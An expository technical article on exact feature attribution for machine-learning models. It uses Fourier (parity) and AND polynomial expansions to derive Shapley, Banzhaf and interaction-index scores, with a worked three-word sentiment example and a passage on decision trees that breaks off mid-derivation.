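# Exact feature attribution from Fourier and low-degree polynomial expansions

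## Functions of on/off features and their polynomial expansions

Feature attribution methods explain a single output of a machine-learning model. They split the input into parts, such as the words of a sentence or the patches of an image, and give each part a number for its share in the output. Many of the best-known methods get these numbers by removing some of the parts, running the model again, and measuring what changes. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, counted 26 existing methods that do this. The methods differ in how they remove a part, which behaviour of the model they examine, and how they summarize the results.

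Once somebody has settled how to remove a part, what remains is a function of n on/off switches, and such a function has two standard expansions as a polynomial. If the polynomial happens to be short, a feasible number of model runs can recover the whole of it, and the usual attributions follow from its coefficients by arithmetic. (Most of the difficulty sits in that "if".)

These tools are much older than the models they are now used to explain. One expansion uses functions that Joseph Walsh introduced in 1923, according to the historical notes in the textbook *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (O'Donnell, 2021). The other was developed in game theory, with players in place of features, in the work of Lloyd Shapley and John Harsanyi in the 1950s and 1960s. The problem of finding the coefficients from few samples comes from learning theory. *Three lectures on Fourier analysis and learning theory*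 (Zhang, 2024) takes a 1993 algorithm of Linial, Mansour and Nisan as the classical starting point.

### From a model to a function on the cube

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) use the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress" as the running example in *SPEX*. It has six words, so n = 6, and the model is a sentiment classifier that outputs a score for the positive class. Replacing "never" with a neutral placeholder changes the score from positive to negative. There are $2^6 = 64$ ways to choose which words to keep, including all or none of them, and the classifier gives a score for each.

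A mask $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ records which features are kept ($x_i = 1$) and which are removed ($x_i = 0$). The value function f maps each mask to the model's output on the masked input. The masks are the $2^n$ corners of an n-dimensional cube, where two corners share an edge if they differ in one feature, and f assigns a number to each corner. It is often easier to name a mask by the set of features it keeps, so f(S) means the value at the mask that keeps exactly the features in S. N is the set of all n features.

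The output must be a single number. A classifier provides one directly. For a model that writes text, Kang and colleagues record the probability the model assigns to its original answer when parts of the prompt are removed. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* that the same definition applies when the features are training examples, with f(S) as the loss of a model trained only on the examples in S.

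Attribution methods remove features in different ways. Covert and colleagues found some that substitute a neutral value, some that average over a distribution of replacement values, and some that train a separate model for every subset of features. These choices can give different functions f for the same model and input. The results below are exact for whichever f is chosen.

Running the model on every mask in the cube is infeasible when there are many features. Twenty features give 1,048,576 masks, and a hundred give about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$.

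### The AND expansion

The first polynomial multiplies the switches together:

$$f(x) = \sum_{S \subseteq N} a(S) \prod_{i \in S} x_i .$$

The product for S equals 1 when the mask keeps every feature in S and 0 otherwise, so it is the logical AND of those on/off features. For the empty set, the product is 1 by convention, which gives the constant term. The weights a(S) are the Möbius coefficients. Game theorists call them Harsanyi dividends and call the AND functions unanimity games, as in *Polyhedral Methods for Cooperative Games* (2026).

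At the mask that keeps exactly T, only the terms for subsets of T survive, so f(T) is the sum of a(S) over all $S \subseteq T$. Solving these equations from the smallest sets upward gives

$$a(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|} f(T).$$

*Distributing Synergy Functions* (2023) writes out the two-feature case in full. The constant term $a(\varnothing)$ is $f(\varnothing)$, the output with both features absent. The coefficient of feature 1 is $f(\{1\}) - f(\varnothing)$, the change from adding it alone, and likewise for feature 2. The coefficient of the pair is $f(\{1,2\}) - f(\{1\}) - f(\{2\}) + f(\varnothing)$. This is their interaction, the change from adding both features minus the sum of the changes from adding each alone.

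Every f has exactly one such expansion. The functions on $2^n$ masks form a vector space of dimension $2^n$, since each mask contributes one free number. There are also $2^n$ AND functions, one per subset, so it is enough to show that they are linearly independent. Suppose some combination of them, with coefficients not all zero, is zero at every mask. Among the sets with non-zero coefficients, pick an S that contains no smaller such set. At the mask that keeps exactly S, the term for any other set T is zero, either because T includes a removed feature or because T lies strictly inside S and so has coefficient zero. The combination therefore equals the coefficient of S at this mask, which is not zero, contradicting the assumption. O'Donnell leaves this argument as an exercise, with the minimal set as the hint.

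### The parity expansion

The second polynomial uses a different function for each set, the parity function

$$\chi_S(x) = \prod_{i \in S} (-1)^{x_i},$$

which is +1 if the mask keeps an even number of the features in S and −1 if it keeps an odd number. The Fourier expansion is

$$f(x) = \sum_{S \subseteq N} F(S)\, \chi_S(x), \qquad F(S) = \frac{1}{2^n} \sum_{x} f(x)\, \chi_S(x).$$

The coefficient F(S) is an average over all $2^n$ masks and measures how closely the output follows the parity of S. For the empty set, it is the mean of f.

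The proof uses the inner product of two functions, defined as the average of their product over all masks. Two functions are orthogonal if their inner product is zero. Take two different sets S and T. Some feature i belongs to exactly one of them. Pair every mask with the mask that differs from it only in feature i. Flipping feature i changes the sign of exactly one of $\chi_S$ and $\chi_T$, so their product takes opposite values on the two masks in each pair, and its average over all masks is zero. The product of $\chi_S$ with itself is always 1. The parity functions are therefore orthonormal, which makes them linearly independent, and since there are again $2^n$ of them, they form a basis. Taking the inner product of the expansion with $\chi_S$ eliminates every term except F(S), which gives the coefficient formula.

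The AND functions lack this property. Grabisch and Labreuche (2016) mention this drawback in *A note on the Sobol' indices and interactive criteria* before they turn to parities. For instance, the AND of one feature and the AND of that feature with another are both 1 whenever the mask keeps both features, and neither is ever negative, so their product cannot average to zero.

Computing a(S) requires running the model only on the $2^{|S|}$ masks inside S, so a pair needs four runs however many other features there are. Computing F(S) exactly requires all $2^n$ masks, but F(S) is less sensitive to noise. If every run has an independent random error of variance $\sigma^2$, the alternating sum for a(S) has error variance $2^{|S|}\sigma^2$, while the average for F(S) has error variance $\sigma^2/2^n$. Kang and colleagues chose the parity basis partly for its robustness to noise.

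Once all the values of f are known, the fast Walsh–Hadamard transform, which O'Donnell describes, computes all the Fourier coefficients with $n2^n$ additions and subtractions. For twenty features that is about 21 million operations, whereas applying the formula to each set separately would take about a trillion. Most of the computation goes into running the model on about a million masks to get the values of f.

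Some papers use 1 to mean "removed". This convention flips the sign of F(S) for every set S with an odd number of features. It also gives the AND coefficients different values, because they then describe features that are missing together.

### Degree, sparsity and Parseval's identity

The degree of f is the number of features in the largest set with a non-zero coefficient, and it is the same in the parity and AND expansions. Substituting $(-1)^{x_i} = 1 - 2x_i$ into the parity of S and multiplying out gives a combination of ANDs of subsets of S. The reverse substitution, $x_i = (1 - (-1)^{x_i})/2$, turns an AND into a combination of parities of its subsets. AND terms on at most k features therefore span the same functions as parity terms on at most k features, a fact that Fumagalli and colleagues rely on. In game theory, a function of degree at most k that is zero when all the players are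 absent is called a k-additive game.

A low degree greatly reduces the number of unknown coefficients. A function of 100 features and degree 2 has at most 1 + 100 + 4,950 = 5,051 non-zero coefficients.

Sparsity measures how many coefficients are non-zero or, for real models, not negligible. Kang and colleagues call f sparse if F(S) is close to zero for most sets, and of low degree if the large coefficients belong to small sets. Unlike degree, sparsity depends on the basis, as the AND and XOR of two features show. AND is 1 when both features are present, and XOR ("exclusive or") is 1 when exactly one is.

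| Function | AND expansion | Parity expansion | Mean of f² | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | $x_1x_2$ | $\frac14 - \frac14\chi_1 - \frac14\chi_2 + \frac14\chi_{12}$ | 1/4 | 3/16 |
| XOR | $x_1 + x_2 - 2x_1x_2$ | $\frac12 - \frac12\chi_{12}$ | 1/2 | 1/4 |

The AND and XOR of two features both have degree 2, but AND has one AND term or four parity terms, while XOR has three AND terms or two parity terms. The difference grows quickly with the number of features. The AND of ten features can be written as a single AND term or as 1,024 parity terms, each with a coefficient of size 1/1,024. The parity of ten features, as a 0/1 function, can be written as two parity terms or as 1,023 AND terms. Those AND terms have coefficients as large as 512 in absolute value, but they always sum to 0 or 1.

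The last two columns of the table illustrate Parseval's identity:

$$\frac{1}{2^n}\sum_x f(x)^2 = \sum_{S \subseteq N} F(S)^2 .$$

Parseval's identity states that the mean of f² over all masks equals the sum of the squared Fourier coefficients. To prove it, square the Fourier expansion and average over all masks; orthogonality removes the cross terms. The sum is 4 × 1/16 = 1/4 for the AND of two features and 2 × 1/4 = 1/2 for their XOR. The empty set's coefficient is the mean of f, so leaving it out of the sum gives the variance of f over random masks. The identity does not hold in general for the coefficients of the expansion in ANDs of features. For XOR, the squares of those coefficients sum to 6, while the mean of f² is 1/2.

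If a surrogate, a simpler function used in place of f, keeps the constant and some of the parity terms with their exact coefficients, then by Parseval's identity its mean squared error is the sum of the squares of the coefficients it drops. Its faithfulness, $R^2$, is the share of the variance of f that it reproduces. Dropping the pair term from AND leaves a function that treats the features separately and has $R^2 = 2/3$. Dropping the pair term from XOR leaves only the constant, with $R^2 = 0$. No explanation that adds up separate effects of the two features can do better than that constant.

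### Shapley and Banzhaf values

Most people who want an explanation want one number per feature rather than $2^n$ coefficients. To compute it, we start with the marginal contribution of feature $i$ to a set $S$ that lacks it, $f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)$, and choose how to average this over the possible $S$.

For the Shapley value, start with every feature removed and put them back one at a time in a random order. Note how much the output changes at the moment when feature i returns. The Shapley value is the average of that change over all n! orders:

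$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr].$$

The fraction is the probability that the features put back before i are exactly those in S. Each size of S, from 0 to n − 1, gets the same total weight, 1/n. There are few very small or very large sets, so each one has a large weight.

As Fumagalli and colleagues note, Shapley proved in 1953 that this is the only rule with all four of the following properties. Efficiency means that the values add up to $f(N) - f(\varnothing)$, the output for the full input minus the output for the empty one. Symmetry means that two interchangeable features get equal values. The dummy property means that a feature that never changes the output gets zero. Linearity means that a feature's value for a sum of two functions is the sum of its values for each function.

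The Banzhaf value gives every set the same weight, as if a fair coin decided for each other feature whether it stays:

$$\beta_i = \frac{1}{2^{n-1}} \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr].$$

For a function of degree 1, the marginal contribution of i is the same whatever other features are present, so its Shapley and Banzhaf values both equal a({i}). *Learning to Understand* (2024) also reports this agreement. The two values can differ when larger sets have nonzero coefficients. In the AND of three features, a feature changes the output only when the other two are already present. This has probability 1/3 if the features are added in random order (the Shapley value) and 1/4 if a fair coin toss decides whether each of the other two is present (the Banzhaf value). The three Shapley values add up to 1, the whole change in output, and the three Banzhaf values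 add up to 3/4.

For XOR, restoring a feature raises the output by 1 if the other is absent and lowers it by 1 if the other is present. Both averages are therefore zero for both features, even though the features together completely determine the output. The pair coefficient, which is −1/2 in the parity basis and −2 in the AND basis, captures the interaction that these averages miss.

### What the coefficients determine, and the cost of finding them

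For any value function f, the $2^n$ coefficients together determine it completely, and therefore determine any attribution that is a function of f. A particular attribution may need far fewer coefficients. The Shapley and Banzhaf values, for example, are both short weighted sums of coefficients in either basis. The expansion can't be used to choose between these two values, because that choice depends on which average answers the question at hand.

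A query is one run of the model on one mask. Without any assumption about f, recovering the coefficients exactly requires querying every mask, since the value at an unqueried corner of the cube could be anything. If the degree is known to be at most d, the formula for a(S) needs only the masks that keep at most d features. For a degree-2 function of 100 features, 5,051 queries are then enough to find every coefficient, provided that the degree really is 2 and the outputs are free of noise. Sparsity could lower the count further, but the sets with non-zero coefficients are not known in advance.

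The answer also depends on how the masks are chosen and how much error is tolerable. In the version Zhang studies, the masks are drawn uniformly at random, and the learner must produce a function whose mean squared distance from f is at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. Other methods use carefully chosen masks and are meant to recover the coefficients exactly.

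## A three-word sentence: which attributions are unique, and given what

With three features, one can work out every quantity defined so far by hand. Take the words "never", "fails" and "impress" from the review that Kang and colleagues use, number them 1, 2 and 3, and suppose that a sentiment classifier has the value function

$$f = -3x_1 - 3x_2 + 2x_3 + 8x_1x_2 + 3x_1x_2x_3 .$$

The numbers are invented, but they are roughly what one would hope for. "Never" and "fails" each lower the score by 3 on their own, and "impress" raises it by 2. Together, "never" and "fails" raise the score, and the whole phrase gets a further 3.

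### Eight scores and two lists of coefficients

Each row below stands for one set of words. The second column gives the classifier's score when given exactly those words, and the last two give the set's coefficients.

| Set | Score f | AND coefficient a | Parity coefficient F |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0.375 |
| never | −3 | −3 | −0.875 |
| fails | −3 | −3 | −0.875 |
| impress | 2 | 2 | −1.375 |
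| never, fails | 2 | 8 | 2.375 |
| never, impress | −1 | 0 | 0.375 |
| fails, impress | −1 | 0 | 0.375 |
| all three | 7 | 3 | −0.375 |

Five AND coefficients and all eight parity coefficients are non-zero. F for "never" and "fails" is the sum of the scores of the masks that keep both words or neither (0 + 2 + 2 + 7 = 11), minus the sum for the masks that keep exactly one (−3 − 3 − 1 − 1 = −8), all divided by 8, which gives 19/8 = 2.375. The whole column can be checked with Parseval's identity, since the sum of the squared parity coefficients must equal the mean of the squared scores, and both are 9.625.

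Either list determines the other. Since $(-1)^{x_i} = 1 - 2x_i$, multiplying out the parity of T produces the AND of every subset S of T, with weight $(-2)^{|S|}$. Collecting terms gives the first formula below, and the reverse substitution gives the second:

$$a(S) = (-2)^{|S|}\sum_{T \supseteq S} F(T), \qquad F(S) = (-1)^{|S|}\sum_{T \supseteq S} \frac{a(T)}{2^{|T|}} .$$

For "never" and "fails", the first formula gives 4 × (2.375 − 0.375) = 8, and the second gives 8/4 + 3/8 = 2.375.

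### Shapley and Banzhaf values from either list

Both values are linear in f, so it is enough to know what they are for a single term.

The AND of the features in S is 1 when all of them are present and 0 otherwise. If we restore the features one at a time in random order, the output changes only when we restore the last member of S. Each member is equally likely to be last, so each has Shapley value 1/|S|. For the Banzhaf value, each other feature is present independently with probability 1/2. A feature i in S then changes the output only if the other |S| − 1 members of S are all present, so its Banzhaf value is $1/2^{|S|-1}$.

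The parity of S takes slightly more work. If k other members of S are already present, adding feature i changes the parity function by $-2(-1)^k$. In a random order, k is equally likely to be any number from 0 to |S| − 1, and the average of $(-1)^k$ over that range is 1/|S| when |S| is odd and 0 when it is even. With fair coins, the average is zero unless S contains nothing but i. So

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \ni i} \frac{a(S)}{|S|} = -2\sum_{\substack{S \ni i \\ |S|\ \text{odd}}} \frac{F(S)}{|S|}, \qquad \beta_i = \sum_{S \ni i} \frac{a(S)}{2^{|S|-1}} = -2F(\{i\}).$$

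The Shapley value of "never" is −3 + 8/2 + 3/3 = 2 from the AND list and −2 × (−0.875 − 0.375/3) = 2 from the parity list. "Fails" has the same value by symmetry, and "impress" has the value 2 + 3/3 = 3. The three values sum to 7, which is the score of the full phrase minus the score of the empty one.

The Banzhaf value of "never" is −3 + 8/2 + 3/4 = 1.75, or −2 × (−0.875). "Fails" again has the same value, "impress" gets 2.75, and the three values sum to 6.25. Each Banzhaf value depends on only one parity coefficient, however many features there are.

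Neither value shows that "never" lowers the score in half of its contexts. The word's marginal contribution is −3 when "fails" is absent, whether or not "impress" is there. When "fails" is present, it is +5 without "impress" and +8 with it. *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2022) points out that Shapley values cannot distinguish separate effects from interactions. Here, the additive function $2x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_3$ has the same Shapley values as f. As a surrogate for f, it has $R^2 = -0.67$, worse than always predicting the mean. The best additive surrogate uses the Banzhaf values as slopes and reaches 0.36.

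Even the ranking of the words depends on the summary. Besides these two scores, *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) lists a feature's influence, the sum of $F(S)^2$ over all sets S that contain the feature. Influence is 6.69 for "never" and for "fails" but 2.31 for "impress", the word with the highest Shapley and Banzhaf values. Influence squares the changes, so positive and negative contributions don't cancel.

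### What has to be fixed first

The previous section proved that f has exactly one expansion in each basis, but f itself depends on the removal method. *PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026) points out that even methods that average over replacement values can differ, because some take the remaining features into account and others do not.

Suppose a different placeholder lowered the score of "impress" alone from 2 to 1 and left the other seven scores unchanged. The coefficient of "impress" would fall from 2 to 1, the coefficients of its pairs with "never" and "fails" would rise from 0 to 1, and the three-word coefficient would fall from 3 to 2. The AND expansion would therefore grow from five terms to seven. The Shapley values would change less, to about 2.17 for "never", 2.17 for "fails" and 2.67 for "impress".

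Bordt and von Luxburg prove more generally that if a model is written as a sum of parts, one for each subset of features, and each part depends only on the features in its subset, then some value function has exactly those parts as its AND terms. The expansion is unique for a given value function, but the model alone does not determine it.

The coefficients also depend on the basis, and parities and ANDs are not the only options. The OR of a set is 1 if the mask keeps at least one of its features. Butler and colleagues derive the conversion from parity coefficients to ORs, and for the three-word function it gives

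$$f = 8\,[1] + 8\,[2] + 5\,[3] - 11\,[1\text{ or }2] - 3\,[1\text{ or }3] - 3\,[2\text{ or }3] + 3\,[1\text{ or }2\text{ or }3],$$

where each bracket is 1 if the mask keeps a word named in it. "Never" has coefficient −3 in the AND expansion and +8 in the OR expansion. The pair "never" and "fails" has +8 in the first, −11 in the second, and 2.375 in the parity expansion.

All of these are correct. The AND coefficient of "never" is the effect of adding it to an empty sentence, and its OR coefficient is the effect of removing it from the full one, 7 − (−1) = 8. Reading coefficients directly as attributions therefore means choosing a reference point, perhaps without noticing. Shapley and Banzhaf values do not depend on this choice, since their definitions use only the scores. In an OR term, the first member added produces the whole change, so each member again gets an equal share, and the Shapley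 value of "never" is 8 − 11/2 − 3/2 + 3/3 = 2.

*Distributing Synergy Functions* gives an argument for preferring ANDs. If every subset may have its own score, only the AND coefficients satisfy four conditions. The scores must add up to the total change, a set with an irrelevant feature must score zero, and adding a function with no interaction in a set S must leave the score of S unchanged. Finally, S must score zero if its features have no effect when all other features are absent. The OR coefficients also satisfy the first three conditions, so only the fourth rules them out, and that condition already uses the empty sentence as the reference point.

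The features are also a choice. If we treat "never fails" as a single feature, the four remaining scores are 0, 2, 2 and 7. The phrase's Shapley value is then (2 + 5)/2 = 3.5, whereas the Shapley values of the two separate words added up to 4. Its Banzhaf value is also 3.5, which equals the sum for the separate words, 1.75 + 1.75. In *Faith-Shap*, Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022) call this property 2-efficiency, and it replaces efficiency in the axioms that uniquely determine the Banzhaf value. The property is useful when it's unclear whether to split a text into words or phrases, but Banzhaf values needn't add up to the score.

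### Three ways to score a pair

Eight coefficients are easy to read, but a long text has far too many. A common compromise is to report a score for every set of up to k features and divide the terms for larger sets among these scores. The number k is called the order of the explanation, and a rule for computing the scores is called an interaction index.

Most indices start from how much two features affect each other in a given context. For features i and j and a set T that contains neither, define

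$$\Delta_{ij} f(T) = f(T \cup \{i,j\}) - f(T \cup \{i\}) - f(T \cup \{j\}) + f(T).$$

For "never" and "fails", this is 2 + 3 + 3 + 0 = 8 without "impress" and 7 + 1 + 1 + 2 = 11 with it. Larger sets S have an analogous alternating sum, $\Delta_S f(T)$. We still need to choose how to average these sums over the contexts T.

The four axioms for the Shapley value extend to sets of features. Linearity and symmetry carry over almost unchanged. The dummy axiom gives zero to every set that contains an irrelevant feature, and efficiency requires the scores of all non-empty sets up to size k to add up to $f(N) - f(\varnothing)$. Only the Shapley value satisfies these axioms when k = 1, but many indices satisfy them for larger k, as Tsai and colleagues and *SHAP-IQ* (2023) both note, so each index needs a further condition to make it unique.

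The Shapley interaction index, which Grabisch and Roubens axiomatized in 1999, gives up efficiency. It keeps the ordinary Shapley values for single features and adds a recursive axiom: the score of a pair is the Shapley value of i when j is always present, minus the Shapley value of i when j is absent. With "fails" always present, "never" contributes 5 or 8, for a Shapley value of 6.5. With "fails" absent, its value is −3. The pair therefore scores 6.5 − (−3) = 9.5. In general,

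$$I(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq N\setminus S} \frac{|T|!\,(n-|S|-|T|)!}{(n-|S|+1)!}\,\Delta_S f(T) = \sum_{T \supseteq S} \frac{a(T)}{|T|-|S|+1} .$$

For the three-word function, the contexts with and without "impress" get equal weight, and the average of 8 and 11 is again 9.5. The advantage is that each score has its own meaning, which doesn't depend on the order one reports.

The Shapley-Taylor index restores efficiency. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, add an axiom about functions that consist of a single AND term on a set T: no proper subset of T with fewer than k features may receive any of it. Terms of size up to k then stay where they are, and each larger term splits equally among its subsets of size k:

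$$I_k(S) = \begin{cases} a(S) & |S| < k \\[4pt] \displaystyle\sum_{T \supseteq S} a(T)\Big/\binom{|T|}{k} & |S| = k. \end{cases}$$

The pair "never" and "fails" has its own term of 8 and gets one third of the three-word term, so it scores 9. This score is also a weighted average of the pair's interaction in two contexts, with weight 2/3 on the empty context and 1/3 on the one with "impress". Dhamdhere and colleagues want the scores of small sets to include only small interactions, just as the low-order terms of a Taylor series come from derivatives at the starting point. (The index is a Taylor expansion of the extension of f to fractional inputs, with the remainder assigned to the sets of size k.) They concede that the scores for sets of size k mix interactions of that size with larger ones.

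One can also define this index by adding the features in a random order, and *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) observes that any other distribution over orders would also preserve efficiency. For example, the fixed order "never", "fails", "impress" assigns the whole three-word term to the pair "fails" and "impress", and the pair "never" and "fails" scores 8. That rule breaks symmetry, though this might be desirable for words in a sentence.

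Faith-Shap begins from approximation. Tsai and colleagues look for the polynomial of degree k that best reproduces f, minimizing the squared error over masks with weight

$$\mu(S) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

and requiring an exact match at the empty and full masks. Its coefficients are the scores. For k = 1 they are the Shapley values, a known fact that the authors take as their model for larger k. They prove that, among all indices that come from a weighted fit of this kind, this is the only one with all four extended axioms. In terms of AND coefficients, writing s and t for the sizes of S and T,

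$$I_k(S) = a(S) + (-1)^{k-s}\,\frac{s}{k+s}\binom{k}{s}\sum_{\substack{T \supset S \\ t > k}} \frac{\binom{t-1}{k}}{\binom{t+k-1}{k+s}}\,a(T).$$

At order 2, a three-feature term adds half its size to each of its pairs and subtracts a sixth of its size from each of its single features. So the pair "never" and "fails" scores 8 + 1.5 = 9.5.

Two of these indices have Banzhaf counterparts, which are simpler in the parity basis. All sums below run over sets T that contain S:

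| Index | From AND coefficients | From parity coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | sum of a(T)/(t − s + 1) | $(-2)^s$ × sum of F(T)/(t − s + 1) over T with t − s even |
| Banzhaf interaction | sum of $a(T)/2^{t-s}$ | $(-2)^s F(S)$ |
| Faith-Banzhaf, order k | a(S) + $(-1)^{k-s}$ × sum of $\binom{t-s-1}{k-s}a(T)/2^{t-s}$ over T with t > k | $(-2)^s$ × sum of F(T) over T with t ≤ k |

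Faith-Banzhaf is the version of Faith-Shap in which every mask has equal weight, so by Parseval's identity the fit keeps only the parity terms up to size k. Kang and colleagues derive the parity column. The corresponding table by Butler and colleagues lists the Banzhaf interaction index as −2F(S), which is correct only for single features. For the pair "never" and "fails", that formula would give −4.75 instead of 9.5.

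### Where the indices part at order 2

| Set | AND terms up to size 2 | Shapley interaction | Shapley-Taylor | Faith-Shap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| never | −3 | 2 | −3 | −3.5 |
| fails | −3 | 2 | −3 | −3.5 |
| impress | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| never, fails | 8 | 9.5 | 9 | 9.5 |
| never, impress | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| fails, impress | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Sum | 4 | 19.5 | 7 | 7 |

The pair scores differ only because of the three-word term. It makes "never" and "impress" look like an interacting pair under all three indices, although their AND coefficient is zero.

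Splitting each pair score equally between its two words turns both efficient columns back into Shapley values. For "never", this gives −3 + (9 + 1)/2 = 2 under Shapley-Taylor and −3.5 + (9.5 + 1.5)/2 = 2 under Faith-Shap. The results must match because equal splitting preserves linearity, symmetry, the dummy property and efficiency, and only the Shapley value has all four. Fumagalli and colleagues use such a conversion in their method for estimating Shapley values. Since the single-word values after splitting are the same, they cannot help anyone choose between Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap.

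The columns do differ in accuracy when used as surrogates. The Shapley-Taylor polynomial is exact at the empty mask, the three one-word masks and the full phrase, and it is off by 1 on each two-word mask. Faith-Shap is exact only at the empty and full masks and is off by 0.5 on the other six. $R^2$ is 0.96 for Shapley-Taylor and 0.98 for Faith-Shap, compared with 0.88 for dropping the three-word term.

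The Shapley interaction index and Faith-Shap give the same pair scores here, but only because no term has more than three features. In an AND of four features, each pair gets 1/3 under the Shapley interaction index, 3/10 under Faith-Shap and 1/6 under Shapley-Taylor. The scores of the six pairs sum to 2, 1.8 and 1, respectively. Faith-Shap brings its total down to 1 by giving each single feature −0.2, even though no feature of an AND ever lowers the output.

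Dhamdhere and colleagues object to the Shapley interaction index because it inflates interactions in this way. For $x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + c\,x_1x_2x_3$ they expect each feature to get 1 and each pair c/3, as under their own index. The Shapley interaction index gives each pair c/2. If one subtracts half of each pair score from the Shapley values to make the total come out right, each single feature is left with 1 − c/6, which is negative for c above 6. (The paper prints 1 − c/3, but that does not follow from its own formula, and the scores would then fail to add up.)

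Their other example is a majority vote among three features, which outputs 1 if at least two are present. Although winning takes two features, every pair has a Shapley interaction score of zero. The Shapley-Taylor index instead gives 1/3 to each pair and zero to single features. This argument is weaker than it looks, because Faith-Shap, which is efficient, also gives zero to every pair, and gives 1/3 to each single feature. The best quadratic approximation to this vote under Faith-Shap's weights is additive.

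Tsai and colleagues give a counterexample to Shapley-Taylor. Eleven people work on a task that needs at least two of them. Each person adds 1 to the payoff, and each pair subtracts p because the two may not get along. They argue that a sensible explanation gives each person about 1 and each pair about −p. For p = 0.1, Faith-Shap gives each person 0.95 and each pair −0.091. Shapley-Taylor gives each person 0, because nobody achieves anything alone, and each pair +0.1, so that the scores sum to the full team's payoff. For p = 0.2, the full team's payoff is 0 and so is every Shapley-Taylor score, although every team of two to ten people has a positive payoff.

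That is a serious problem if the question is how people contribute to a typical team, but 0 is the right answer if the question is what one person would achieve starting from nothing. *Distributing Synergy Functions* concludes that the choice of index has to follow from the goal, and these examples are consistent with that. Faith-Shap has a practical advantage because one can estimate it by regression. On 15-word movie reviews, it needed about 890 model runs to reach an accuracy that took Shapley-Taylor about 2,780.

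Both groups found interactions like the one in "never fails" in real text. Tsai and colleagues applied Faith-Shap to BERT, a language model, as it classified movie reviews. The strongest pair in one positive review was "Never forgot", with a score of 0.818. Dhamdhere and colleagues applied Shapley-Taylor to a sentence saying that fans "won't be disappointed" and found an interaction worth 0.778 of the total change.

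### When the indices agree

It is tempting to say that none of this matters if the order is high enough, because the indices all agree once k is at least the degree of f. That is true of some of them. To test it, delete the three-word term, which leaves a function of degree 2, and compute each index at order 2:

| Index | never | fails | impress | never, fails | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND coefficients | −3 | −3 | 2 | 8 | 4 |
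| Shapley-Taylor | −3 | −3 | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| Faith-Shap | −3 | −3 | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| n-Shapley Values | −3 | −3 | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| Shapley interaction | 1 | 1 | 2 | 8 | 12 |
| Recursive Shapley | −1 | −1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

For Shapley-Taylor, agreement follows from the formula, since there are no larger terms to share out. For Faith-Shap and Faith-Banzhaf, a polynomial of degree k can now match f at every mask, so the best fit is f itself. Bordt and von Luxburg proposed the n-Shapley Values, where n is the order. At order 2, these are the Shapley interaction scores with half of each pair's score subtracted from the score of each feature in the pair. Higher orders need further, similar corrections. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that n-Shapley, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap all reduce to the AND terms.

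Their theorem assumes the model is a sum of terms with at most n features each. The result holds if one fills in removed features without regard to those that remain. If one fills them in conditionally on the remaining features, the theorem also requires the features to be independent. Otherwise the removal step can create interactions that the model lacks, and the value function then has a higher degree than the model.

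The Shapley interaction index agrees only on the highest-order interaction. Its pair score is 8, but its single-feature scores are still Shapley values, which each include half of the pair term, so the sum of all the scores counts that term twice. Raising the order doesn't fix this. For the original three-word function at order 3, the pair "never" and "fails" scores 8 under Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap but 9.5 under the Shapley interaction index. The Banzhaf interaction index has the same problem.

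Recursive Shapley, which *Distributing Synergy Functions* works out in detail, shows that efficiency is not enough either. It divides f among the features by Shapley value and then divides each share again in the same way, so half of a pair term goes to the pair and a quarter to each member. The rule satisfies all four extended axioms, yet it assigns 4 to a pair whose AND coefficient is 8. It does not meet the requirement that a term with at most k features stay with its own set, but the paper also gives a modified version that does.

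On real text, agreement comes gradually. Kang and colleagues fitted these indices to a sentiment classifier on reviews of 8 to 15 words and measured $R^2$ on random masks. Between orders 2 and 4, Faith-Shap's $R^2$ rose from 0.93 to 1.00 and Shapley-Taylor's from 0.72 to 0.92. They estimated the Shapley-Taylor scores by sampling, so sampling error may explain some of the remaining gap. On reviews of 16 to 31 words, Shapley-Taylor's $R^2$ was 0.46 at order 2 and −710.85 at order 3.

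## Decision trees: exact attributions from an expansion that can be read off

With three words, we could run the classifier on all eight masks. A decision tree with hundreds of features has too many masks for that, but we can read the coefficients from its structure instead. A decision tree tests one feature at a time, branches on the answer, and outputs the number stored at the leaf it reaches. Its depth d is the largest number of tests on any path.

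Take the tree "if $x_1$, then 5 or 1 according to $x_2$; else 2 or 0 according to $x_3$". Each leaf contributes its number times a product that equals 1 exactly when the mask leads to that leaf:

$$f = 5x_1x_2 + x_1(1-x_2) + 2(1-x_1)x_3 = x_1 + 4x_1x_2 + 2x_3 - 2x_1x_3 .$$

In a tree of depth d, no path has more than d tests, so no product has more than d factors. The tree's expansion therefore has degree at most d, however many features the tree uses.

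### From splits to parity terms

Multiplying out every leaf separately repeats work, since leaves share most of their paths. Gorji, Amrollahi and Krause (2024), in *Amortized SHAP Values via Sparse Fourier Function Approximation*, use a recursion that goes back to Kushilevitz and Mansour in the early 1990s. Suppose the top of the tree tests feature i, and let $f_0$ and $f_1$ be the subtrees for i removed and i kept. Then

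$$f = \frac{1+\chi_i}{2}\,f_0 + \frac{1-\chi_i}{2}\,f_1 = \frac{f_0+f_1}{2} + \chi_i\,\frac{f_0-f_1}{2} .$$

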